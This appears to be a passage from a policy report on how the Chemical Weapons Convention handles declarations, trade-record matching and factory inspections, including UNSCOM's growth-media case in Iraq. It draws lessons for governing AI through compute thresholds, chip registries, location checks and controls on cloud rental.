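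A declaration filed on time can still go out of date. A plant that closes during 2026 stays on the OPCW's list until the next yearly update arrives in 2027. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which collects American companies' declarations, therefore invites owners to report such a closure on a separate form. BIS then tells the OPCW, so that inspectors don't visit the closed plant in the first three months of 2027.

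Some companies do not know that they have anything to declare. The term "chemical weapons" means little to a paint or drug manufacturer that has never handled a listed chemical, yet its plant must be declared if it makes 31 tonnes of a single fluorine compound. Poor turnout at the US government's seminars in 1993 suggests that such firms are hard to reach. Governments also struggle with the definitions. The Secretariat trains officials who have trouble identifying declarable activities. In 2022, 25 years after the treaty took effect, the revised edition of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* added a flowchart for deciding whether a substance counts as an unlisted organic chemical.

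Inspections reveal other mistakes. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, 108 ended with a recommendation that the state add information to its declarations. Three of the 137 OCPF inspections were at sites that were open to inspection only because the state had declared them wrongly. If those 137 were typical, roughly 100 of the 4,441 OCPFs open to inspection would be open by mistake, though three cases are too few for a firm estimate.

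The 200 inspections left no uncertainties on record, though 11 raised issues that needed further attention. Most of the errors inspectors find are therefore gaps in paperwork. These gaps still waste effort, because a team sent to the wrong factory misses the one it should have visited.

### Making companies answer

A company is legally required to supply figures only if its own country's law says so. The OPCW looks for seven basic measures in each member state: definitions, controls on toxic chemicals and their trade, prohibitions, penalties, criminal law that applies abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a National Authority. States with declarable industry need further rules so that someone has the power to demand production figures.

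By July 2025, 166 of the 193 members had reported some implementing law, and 130 had reported laws that covered all seven measures, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The other 27 had adopted no law or sent no information, and only nine of them answered the Secretariat's request for an update that year. Some states with declarable plants had still not reported the additional rules those plants require. In 2008, by industry's account, more than half of members lacked the necessary laws.

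Governments report these figures themselves. Some reported weaker laws in 2025 than in earlier years, then amended their answers when the Secretariat asked about the change. The Secretariat attributed such discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping, which is plausible because officials change jobs and few people in a small ministry will remember a chemical weapons law.

Britain is an example of a working system. The law specifies who must provide information, and the same office collects the figures and hosts the inspectors. The ministry must report to Parliament every year, which lets outsiders follow the figures over time. In its latest report, it says that Britain met all its international deadlines. The number of organisations declaring unlisted organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, and the number declaring Schedule 3 chemicals fell from 14 to none. These counts could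 have fallen because plants closed, moved below the threshold or stopped reporting, and the yearly totals alone can't separate these causes.

### Why declarations cannot prove completeness

Inspectors check declared plants, so they may discover on arrival that a site doesn't belong on a state's list, as they did three times in 2024. But no inspection is scheduled for a site that a state wrongly leaves out, so nobody has an occasion to notice the omission. The error rate that inspectors measure therefore applies only to listed plants, and the rate of omissions could be much higher or lower.

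A missing declaration is also hard to interpret. The treaty does not require a state with no relevant activity to send one, although some do so voluntarily. In 2024, 91 of the 193 members sent no declaration for the previous year. Most of them probably had nothing to declare, but a government that had never checked would also have sent nothing.

The Secretariat can catch some gaps by comparing declarations from different years. It contacted eight states that had declared activities for 2022 but sent nothing for 2023, and asked whether those activities were still declarable. This method can't reveal a plant that was never declared.

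Yearly declarations help a government find plants it did not know about, because officials who must produce the list have a reason to look for missing firms. A dishonest government can still leave plants off the list, and finding them takes information that it does not control, such as its trading partners' records. Syria's first declaration, for example, left out parts of its weapons programme. Even a false declaration has some use, because it commits the government to an account that later evidence can contradict.

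### What AI developers must report now

The European Union has the closest thing to a declaration threshold for AI. Its AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of when a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, or of when the company knows that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", so the company must also test it, limit its risks and report serious incidents. The company may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission publishes a list of these models, subject to trade secrets, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the rules.

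California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The act does not require developers to announce a training run before it starts. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

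The United States briefly had a broader scheme. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. BIS, which also gathers chemical declarations, proposed in September 2024 to collect the AI reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Under these rules, a company reports to a single government, or to the Commission in the EU. No international body receives or compares the reports the way the OPCW does for chemicals.

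### What an AI treaty could ask states to list

Declarations under an AI treaty could cover chips, data centres, training runs and models. A state might report how many advanced AI chips each owner holds and where. For each large data centre, it could give the operator, address, power supply and computing capacity, much as states now give the owner and location of a chemical plant. EU energy rules already require yearly reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, but the reports cover energy use, not what the machines compute.

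Training runs would suit the Schedule 2 method, with a forecast before and a report afterwards. The state would declare the developer, the data centre, the dates and the total number of operations. For a finished model, it could add where copies are stored and who can use it. Rivals would learn less about a developer's methods if compute were reported in ranges, as OCPFs report tonnage. The declaration could omit the training data and technique, just as chemical declarations omit a firm's process.

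The chemical calendar would be too slow, as a worked example shows. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that the developer gets 35 percent of the theoretical maximum:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.86 million seconds ≈ 33 days

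The same machines would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in a little over three days. If the run began on 1 January 2027, it would finish in early February. Under the chemical treaty's calendar, the report on that year's activity would not be due until the end of March 2028, almost fourteen months later. A forecast by 1 November 2026 would help, but developers often change their plans. The treaty's five-day rule for extra Schedule 2 work would fit AI better than its yearly deadlines.

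Assuming 50 percent use of the chips, the run takes 23 days, and at 25 percent it takes 46. A developer with 10,000 chips would need about eleven months, so a rule that covered only very large data centres could miss a developer willing to wait that long. The declaration would also have to specify the number format, because a chip performs more operations a second when it works with less precise numbers.

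Declaring chips as well as runs would allow a rough check. At 35 percent use, those 100,000 chips could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for eleven runs of 10²⁶. If the state declared only two, inspectors could ask what the chips did for the rest of the year. Often they would have been answering customers' questions, which is hard to confirm from a total, so the check would reduce the room for hidden training but not eliminate it.

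### What a compute threshold misses

Compute is a useful trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but learns what the model can do only by testing it. However, compute is only a rough guide to ability, and the relationship keeps changing. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a developer could use 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained today with 10²⁶. That total would still be above the EU's threshold but far below California's.

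Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. California counts the operations used in later fine-tuning, which is additional training for particular skills, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting the work into stages. Other ways to get a more capable model are harder to count. A small model can learn from a larger one's answers, a process called distillation, and gain much of its skill with a fraction of the compute. A finished model can do better if its user gives it search tools or lets it work longer on each problem, and someone who steals a model file needs no training compute.

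Chemical thresholds have a similar weakness, since 190 tonnes of one unlisted chemical can be more dangerous than 2,000 tonnes of another. This is acceptable under the CWC because the ban does not depend on the thresholds. The EU has a partial equivalent, in that the Commission can place a model below 10²⁵ operations under the stricter rules after considering its abilities, its number of users and other criteria. It seems right to use a compute threshold as an easy way to find the developers who should answer questions first, but falling below it does not show that a model is safe.

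The general purpose criterion would be harder to apply to AI. An unexplained surplus of a toxic chemical is evidence of intent, but the number of copies of a model is weak evidence, because one copy can become a thousand in an afternoon and the same copy can help a student with homework and a criminal with fraud. A model's developer may have only peaceful purposes while some of its users do not.

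AI rules could keep part of the criterion by banning certain purposes, such as training a model of any size to help build biological weapons. Evidence of purpose would come from the training data, the tests that staff ran and the instructions they gave. A company that sells customer-service software but trains its model on laboratory methods for growing dangerous viruses would be in much the same position as the depot owner with too much chlorine. Governments would have to apply such a ban to small developers too.

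But the criterion depends on what people intend, which makes it a poor test for one of the main worries about advanced AI, that a model may cause serious harm neither its developer nor its user wanted. Chlorine in a waterworks has no behaviour of its own that could defeat its owner's peaceful intentions. A rule for AI would have to require evidence of how a model behaves as well as what its owner intends to do with it.

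## Checking declarations against trade records

A government can leave a plant off its declaration, but when a chemical crosses a border, officials in two countries have a reason to record it. The Secretariat compares the exporter's yearly figure for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical with the importer's. If the two differ by more than the chemical's declaration threshold, the OPCW calls the gap a transfer discrepancy (Stimson Center, *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*, 2022). A government that hides its purchases therefore risks being exposed by its suppliers' reports.

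### How the matching works

On the OPCW's form, states enter one yearly total for each chemical and partner country, not a list of shipments. Suppose an exporting country declares that it sent 90 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to a neighbour in 2025, and the neighbour declares that it received 45. The gap exceeds the 30-tonne threshold for Schedule 3, so the Secretariat writes to the states. Officials in the exporting country check the company's shipping records and find that a ship carrying 40 tonnes sailed on 28 December and docked on 6 January. The neighbour counted that cargo in 2026, so the Secretariat deducts it from the gap in both years.

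| Trade year | Exporter declares (tonnes) | Importer declares (tonnes) | Gap | At sea over new year | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 90 | 45 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| 2026 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The five tonnes left over from 2025 are below the threshold, and the Secretariat does not pursue them.

States respond to transfer discrepancies on a standard form. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), officials choose the cause from a list. If the cause was their own mistake, the corrected figure usually amends their declaration. If they have checked their records and found nothing wrong, they can choose "not identified", which confirms their original figure and leaves the discrepancy unexplained.

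Even a perfectly run comparison would miss some things. It finds only mismatches between declarations, so if both governments declare the same 90 tonnes, the Secretariat has no reason to write to either of them, whatever the buyer does with the chemical. Up to 30 tonnes of each Schedule 3 chemical can also go missing between any two countries each year without prompting a letter. The comparison also comes late, because a cargo that left port in January 2025 first appears in a declaration due at the end of March 2026, by which time the buyer has probably used it.

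### Why most of the larger transfers don't match

The OPCW reports that members declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals among themselves for 2023. Of these, 807 were above the declaration threshold, and 567 of those (70 percent) showed discrepancies. Nearly half of the members (89 states) were involved. The Stimson Center reports a similar rate for 2019 (581 of 817 transfers, or 71 percent) and for earlier years.

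The OPCW lists mostly innocent causes for discrepancies. Clerks mistype figures, enter litres as kilograms, or confuse kilograms with tonnes. Some countries read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes and others as fifteen hundred. Declared amounts are too high when someone counts the weight of a whole mixture instead of just the listed chemical in it.

Other gaps arise even when both states follow their own laws. The OPCW does not require states to declare a mixture with 30 percent or less of most Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals, but a state may set a lower limit. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting state counts every mixture above 10 percent and declares 25.8 tonnes, while the importing state counts only mixtures above 30 percent and declares 21. The difference of 4.8 tonnes is well over the one-tonne threshold for that chemical. Gaps also arise when a state applies the threshold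 to each trader separately. The exporting state might then declare 1.2 tonnes and the importing state 2.6, because several small traders shipped the other 1.4 tonnes in amounts too small to report.

Traded chemicals can be hard to identify because customs officers sort goods by international tariff codes, and a single code can cover a whole family of compounds. The *Handbook on Chemicals* page of India's National Authority for the CWC describes a reference list of 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and 2023. One wrong entry can distort the figures for two chemicals, because the tonnes missing under one appear under the other. In another of the OPCW's examples, an exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under the mixture's own registry number, while the importer declares its two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals agree, but the comparison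 produces three discrepancies.

Shipping routes can also cause mismatches between declarations and trade records. An exporter may name the country where a cargo changed ships instead of its final destination. Goods can pass through a free port, an area outside the ordinary customs regime, without the government that has jurisdiction over the port knowing.

So many false alarms make a real one hard to recognise. Suppose five of the 807 larger transfers in 2023 concealed a diversion, and all five produced a discrepancy. An official working through the 567 files would find one real case in every 113. If only 10 percent of honest transfers produced a discrepancy, there would be about 85 files, and one in 17 would be real. At the present rate of about 70 percent, finding a discrepancy can multiply the odds that somebody is cheating by at most about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7). At 10 percent, it could multiply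 them by up to ten.

Trade in Schedule 1 chemicals shows that matching can work. Members declared 29 such transfers for 2023, and in 28 cases the sender and the receiver both reported the transfer. Matching is easier because there are so few transfers and governments give notice of each one separately. Singapore Customs' *Advanced Notification on Transfer of Schedule 1 Chemicals* tells traders to notify the National Authority 45 days before most imports and exports, and again after completing them. Each transfer then has its own file, and officials can settle a mistake while the people who made it still remember the shipment. Extending this procedure to Schedule 2 chemicals would remove much of the year-end confusion, but it would burden companies that ship them every week.

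The OPCW has mostly tried to resolve discrepancies through training. It held a workshop on the subject in Madrid on 29 and 30 October 2024, with 28 participants from 16 states, mainly Western countries and some of their Eastern European trading partners. The OPCW's *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025) records that National Authorities discussed the subject again in The Hague that November, at a meeting with participants from 128 states. Separate courses in Vanuatu and Angola trained customs staff. The figures for 2023 cannot show whether any of this helped, because states had compiled them before the Madrid workshop.

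Better software may help more, since it could catch a misplaced comma before a country submits its declaration. The OPCW is rebuilding the database that holds industry declarations. It had done about 40 percent of the work by the end of 2024 and planned to finish by the end of 2026. It had also paused work on a new data-analysis platform, about 60 percent complete, because other projects took priority. Software will not remove the differences between national thresholds, which only governments can change.

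### Iraq's missing growth media

Trade data had its greatest success two years before the CWC took effect, in a case involving biological rather than chemical weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Iraq insisted it had never had a biological weapons programme, only a military research project with ten staff.

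According to the Middle East Policy Council, UNSCOM discovered in late 1994 that a purchasing division of Iraq's military industry ministry had imported 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq replied that the division had bought them for the health ministry, so that hospitals could diagnose infections.

UNSCOM (1995) explained in April why it did not believe Iraq's claim that it had imported growth media for its hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, the hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the nearly 39,000 kg imported in 1988 would have lasted almost two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years. Hospitals need packages of a kilogram or less, because the contents spoil soon after opening, but the imported media came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order also left out the kinds of media that hospitals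 used most.

Inspectors then compared what had come in with what they could find:

39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found in storage = 17 tonnes unaccounted for

Iraq said that it had sent the 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed them there in 1991, along with all the paperwork. It said none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraqi officials produced delivery documents, then admitted that they had "recreated" them. Meanwhile, the health ministry had kept buying media in kilogram quantities through its own import office. UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of its purchases to produce biological weapons.

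On 1 July 1995 Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, announced that Iraq had supplied information about its biological arsenal, including the whereabouts of the 17 tonnes, according to Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995). Iraq admitted producing biological agents but did not admit putting them in weapons. In August Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents and admitted filling munitions with the agents.

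Iraq made its first admission before the defection, when its story about the media had already collapsed. The trade data therefore deserve much of the credit, though some accounts give it all to the defection. UNSCOM also had other evidence, including suspicious equipment purchases and a secretive plant at Al Hakam that Iraq called an animal feed factory. The defection brought out much that trade data had missed. In October UNSCOM (1995) reported that newly obtained records showed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases for Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment.

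Iraq's biological accounts never fully balanced. UNSCOM (1999) was still waiting for several governments to answer questions about what Iraq had bought abroad, and judged that it had no firm basis for calculating either side of a biological material balance. According to the Commonwealth Institute, the UN inspectors who succeeded UNSCOM still could not verify what had happened to about 2,160 kg of growth media.

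Comparing importers' and exporters' totals, as the OPCW does, would probably have missed the 39 tonnes, because Iraq acknowledged the import and its total could have matched the exporter's. UNSCOM instead traced the goods to their intended users and checked whether the quantity made sense. It also had a Security Council mandate and only one country to concentrate on. The OPCW receives some of the figures needed for a similar check, since Schedule 2 sites declare what they make, consume and trade. But a balance for a whole country would also need the stocks and purchases of all the small users below the declaration thresholds.

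### Rabta and the states outside the treaty

The four states outside the CWC are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Members may not sell them Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, but may sell them Schedule 3 chemicals if the receiving government names the end users and certifies that the buyer will use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on. Britain requires a signed original of this certificate in English and normally accepts it only within six months of its date, according to the UK government's *End user certificate for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 chemicals*.

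Seven members declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members for 2023. The Secretariat cannot match these exports to import declarations, because the buyers' governments don't submit any. It has to rely on end-use certificates, which are reliable only if the people who sign them are honest. Iraq falsified one for a fermenter, naming a different site when the equipment was meant for Al Hakam.

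In the 1980s, the West German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. It used false paperwork to disguise the work as a pharmaceutical factory for a customer in Hong Kong, which was a front company. When the United States raised the matter in 1988, the West German government at first said that it had no proof, although its intelligence service had received reports about Libya's plans years earlier. The scandal broke in the press in January 1989. In 1990 a court sentenced the company's head to five years in prison, and West Germany tightened its export laws.

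Nobody had the job of comparing German exports to Hong Kong with Hong Kong's imports, which might have revealed that the factory never arrived. Libya joined the CWC in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas.

Some Western governments had begun working on the problem before Rabta. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment for its chemical weapons through ordinary trade, and in 1985 Australia responded by bringing together 15 exporting countries to coordinate their controls. This became the Australia Group, which now has 43 members, including the European Union. The members agree on lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment, and each requires its companies to obtain a licence to export them. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, which undertake not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it. This is meant to stop a buyer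 turned down by Germany from placing the order in Italy.

The group has no treaty, inspectors or penalties, and Russia and China are not members. Iran and other developing countries still object, as many did before the Canberra conference, that it restricts trade the CWC promised to leave free. But its lists have advantages over the OPCW's comparison, since they cover equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors and officials examine a sale before the goods leave.

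### Checking the customer

A seller can check all of its own sales, including those it never brings to a government licensing officer. The chemical trade calls these checks "know your customer", a phrase also used in banking. The seller finds out who the buyer is, where the goods will go, and whether the order fits the buyer's business, and refuses the sale or alerts the authorities if the answers do not make sense. A salesperson who knew how hospitals work would have questioned an order for diagnostic media in 100 kg drums.

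Sandia National Laboratories' *TESI User Guide v2* (2024) traces these checks in the chemical trade to the 1990s, when investigations in Iraq and Japan found that governments and terrorists had used front companies to buy chemicals with both civilian and military uses. The buyer in Japan was the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

The OPCW has been drafting international guidelines on such checks, including at a workshop in Nairobi in February 2025 (OPCW, *Strengthening chemical security*, 2025). Later that year the OPCW (2025) asked member states to nominate expert reviewers, including people who buy, sell or distribute chemicals, and scheduled a workshop for 15 December 2025 to discuss their suggestions. Such guidelines are not binding. They should help most with careless sellers, since a dishonest one like Imhausen-Chemie already knows its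 customer, and a well-made front company is designed to pass these checks. But they reach the small distributors that declarations miss, and they cover unlisted chemicals such as chlorine.

### Counting AI chips

AI chips would be easier to match than chemicals. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold on the open market, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the advanced chips that Nvidia and its American rivals design. A few companies' records therefore cover most of the world's supply, whereas 124 states took part in the declared trade in Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023. Each chip can carry its own serial number, so nobody has to convert litres or decide whether a mixture counts. Chips also last for years, while factories use up their chemicals. The biggest gap would be China's own production, led by Huawei, which an international system could cover only with China's cooperation.

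Sales records alone do not show where chips are. In its 2025 fiscal year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18 percent of its revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2 percent. Many companies handle their invoices in Singapore and take delivery elsewhere. Comparing Nvidia's billing with Singapore's imports would therefore show a large discrepancy with a mostly innocent cause, as happens when a chemical exporter names the wrong port.

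Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export the most advanced AI chips to China, though the list of chips covered has changed several times. No rule requires the buyer's government to send a matching import record, and customs codes often group AI chips with ordinary computer parts.

Chip smugglers have used the same methods as the chemical front companies. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. The servers had gone on to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. In November American prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, partly using a Florida company that called itself a property business but had never sold any property. In December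 they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Prosecutors said others in the same network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and described the goods as generic computer parts.

In March 2026, in the largest case, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as the supposed end user. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants filled storage space with dummy servers to deceive auditors checking that the real ones were still there.

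These are only the cases that investigators found, so they are a poor guide to the total. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. One would expect a range that wide when nobody keeps a running count of where chips go after the first sale.

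### Registries and location checks

Several researchers have proposed a chip registry to supply that count. Manufacturers would enter each chip's serial number when they sold it, and every later owner would have to record a resale, a move to another country or the chip's destruction. The registry's staff could then do the same calculation as UNSCOM. If a manufacturer had sold 100,000 chips into a country, and owners there had registered 92,000 and returned 3,000 as faulty, the staff could ask about the remaining 5,000.

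Inspectors would also need to check that registered chips exist. If an owner lists 100,000 chips but has secretly sold 5,000, an inspector who asks to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The Super Micro case suggests that reading a label isn't enough. The inspector would have to switch the chip on and verify its identity through a secret key stored inside it.

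The same key could let a chip report its rough location without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away and cannot be in China. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 30 milliseconds to reply. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler could get round the check by extracting the key and answering from a computer near the server, so the method depends on how well the chip protects the key.

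The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, called for exported AI chips to have location verification and for exporters to report chips that had been diverted. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing location-verification software that customers could choose to install. Optional software would help an honest data centre find stolen chips, but a smuggler would not install it. Chips already sold could not be checked either if their keys or software did not support it.

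Resale is the registry's weakest point. An illegally resold chemical is useful only to someone with a plant that can use it, but a second-hand AI server can run anywhere with enough power and cooling. Small resellers and brokers would have to file reports, and some would not know about the rule, as small chemical firms often did not. The registry could tolerate some gaps, because a few hundred missing chips matter little for training a frontier model. Its staff could set a threshold and concentrate on gaps of thousands of chips.

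### Renting chips from abroad

A developer in any country can train a model without owning chips, by renting computing power from a cloud provider over the internet. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives full of data, to train models on Nvidia chips in a data centre there. If those chips were legally sold, correctly registered and located where their owner said, comparing declarations with trade records would have shown nothing wrong.

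Only the cloud provider can notice, so customer checks matter more for AI than for chemicals. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. It had not adopted the rule when President Biden left office a year later. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the government apply export controls to remote access.

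A provider would be unlikely to overlook a very large customer. The training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would use 100,000 chips for 33 days, or about 79 million chip-hours, and would cost almost $160 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A run a tenth of that size would cost about $16 million, and a developer could rent the chips through several companies with different names. Splitting a run between distant data centres slows it down, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but the developer could rent from resellers whose chips are in the same building, and each reseller would see an ordinary customer. To detect the run, somebody would have to compare the resellers' records, as the Secretariat compares those of exporters and importers, but cloud companies regard their customer lists as trade secrets.

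## How chemical plants are inspected

To verify the figures in declarations and trade records, the OPCW in The Hague sends small teams of inspectors to some of the factories that states have declared. These inspections are routine and do not imply suspicion, and the inspectors' instructions vary little from site to site. Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate, that the site is not secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting listed chemicals to a banned use.

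### Choosing a site and giving notice

*Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms that may be inspected, describes how the OPCW chooses sites. A computer program helps by weighing the risk suggested by a site's declaration and the time since its last inspection. In Britain, inspectors have returned to Schedule 1 sites every two to three years and to Schedule 2 sites every three to four. For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the program runs a kind of weighted lottery, so the ministry can't tell owners how often to expect an inspection. If a site is in both of these categories, an inspection under either one counts for both and lowers its odds of being chosen again.

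The treaty also limits the number of Schedule 3 and OCPF visits a country must accept each year to three plus 5 percent of its declared sites in those two categories, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 40 such sites can receive up to five visits, or one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 can receive only 20, or one for every 50. Plants in countries with the largest chemical industries are therefore the least likely to be inspected.

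Notice periods and time limits are tighter for the more dangerous chemicals:

| Type of site | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Records the team checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team enters the country | No limit | Three previous years |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before it reaches the site | 96 hours | Three previous years |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before it reaches the site | 24 hours | Previous year |
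| OCPF | 120 hours before it reaches the site | 24 hours | Previous year |

The team gets up to 24 more hours to write its report, and the two sides can agree to extend the inspection. Five days' notice gives a cheat time to rinse out a reactor and drive some drums away, but rewriting a year of invoices so that they still agree with those of suppliers and customers is much harder in that time. The OPCW reports that member states discussed longer notice periods in 2024, which would make it easier to arrange visas and escorts but also to hide evidence.

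### Inside the factory

Most teams have two to four inspectors. All are nationals of member states, and the host government has accepted each of them in advance. In Britain they land at one of six designated airports, where officials open the inspection mandate, check the team's United Nations passports and compare its sealed bags of equipment with an approved list. Three British escorts, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, then take the inspectors to the factory, which they must reach within 12 hours of landing.

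The company first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. Declarations leave out how a plant makes its products, so the team arrives knowing very little. The inspectors may tour the plant to get their bearings, and they then agree on an inspection plan with the company and the escorts.

The physical inspection covers the declared plant and much of what surrounds it, including control rooms, warehouses, laboratories, waste treatment and disused buildings. The inspectors can question staff and watch them take stock, but don't operate any equipment. They also ask to see fire stations and first-aid rooms, because the safety measures there could point to an illicit workshop. Unusually strong air filtration, or a medical room prepared for poisonings that the declared products could not cause, would need an explanation.

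Then the team sits down with the paperwork. For listed chemicals it calculates a mass balance, which compares what came into the site with what was used, sold, wasted and left over. Suppose inspectors visit the imagined additives factory and check its Schedule 2 chemical for 2025:

3 tonnes in stock on 1 January + 14 tonnes bought − 12 tonnes used − 0.5 tonnes lost as waste = 4.5 tonnes that should remain

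If the year-end stock record shows 3 tonnes, the inspectors ask about the other 1.5. They can also check the 12-tonne figure against sales. If the recipe takes 200 kg of the chemical for each tonne of additive, the firm should have made about 60 tonnes of additive, and its sales invoices should add up to roughly that. UNSCOM reasoned the same way about Iraq's growth media, but it had far more time and a mandate covering the whole country.

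An OCPF's records get a lighter check. The team only has to confirm the total quantity of unlisted chemicals that the site made in the previous year, and it has one day for the whole inspection.

Chemical analysis can reveal what false records hide, but inspectors rarely use it. When they do, two more inspectors usually join the team and the host must provide about 20 square metres of laboratory space. Factory staff take the samples while inspectors watch, and the team normally analyses them on site. Samples go to the OPCW's designated laboratories only as a last resort, and in Britain only with the government's agreement. Inspectors used sampling in six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, and in 55 of 1,923 (about 3 percent) from 2015 to 2024, with none in 2021 or 2022.

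### Protecting trade secrets

Negotiators learned from the trial inspections of the 1980s that hosts would not admit inspectors unless they could conceal what they had a right to hide. The resulting rules, known as managed access, let a company remove unrelated papers from an office, cover a machine, switch off displays or limit the number of inspectors who enter a sensitive area. The company can also let inspectors pick one building, filing cabinet or set of documents at random instead of showing them all.

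The company still has to show that it complies. If it covers a reactor, it must find another way to satisfy the team that the reactor isn't making anything banned. The UK government advises firms to use these measures sparingly, because a site that routinely hides things invites suspicion and more questions.

Inspectors may seek only information that the inspection requires, and within the OPCW only staff who need sensitive information may see it. The OPCW classifies this information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, and the company helps choose the level for the report on its inspection. At the end of a British inspection, officials check that the team has erased its computers' hard drives and is not taking any documents without the company's consent. In Britain, unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is a crime.

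Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave the OPCW, and the treaty sets up a commission to settle disputes over leaks. But inspectors may still remember a clever piece of plant design, so the company relies on the visit being short and on its own staff deciding, within limits, what the inspectors see.

### Draft findings and the state's comments

Within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, the inspectors show the company and the National Authority their draft preliminary findings. Both can correct mistakes and object to sensitive details before the team leader and the National Authority sign the findings. Back in The Hague, supervisors question the team leader and may change the text. The final report usually follows within two weeks. The state may comment again, and the report goes to the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

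The OPCW sorts problems into three grades. The mildest is a request for further information, typically made because a declaration has the wrong address, owner or product code. An "issue requiring further attention" covers more serious problems, such as an undeclared plant on the site or a badly wrong tonnage. An "uncertainty" means the inspectors could not do their job, because records were missing or the host kept them out of a building. Every member state hears about an uncertainty and is likely to read it as a sign of a breach. A British firm that caused one could face prosecution.

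Most of the problems inspectors recorded in 2024 were of the mildest grade, and none was recorded as an uncertainty. Since the host can comment on the draft and promise to correct a declaration, a team has little reason to record an uncertainty unless someone obstructs the inspection. The grades are therefore a good measure of cooperation and bookkeeping, but only an indirect measure of hidden weapons work.

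Governments sometimes claim more for a passed inspection than it can show. Inspectors visited three plants in Shanghai and Jiangsu in one week of November 2026. *上海江苏三企业通过禁止化学武器组织现场视察* (2026), the announcement by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, reports that the companies' declarations matched their activities and that they had done nothing the treaty prohibits. Inspectors check the first claim, but the second goes further than a day on site and a year of records can support.

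### The odds of a visit

The chance of a visit differs enormously between types of site. The last column assumes that each year's selection is independent, with equal odds for every site in the category and the same number of visits as in 2024:

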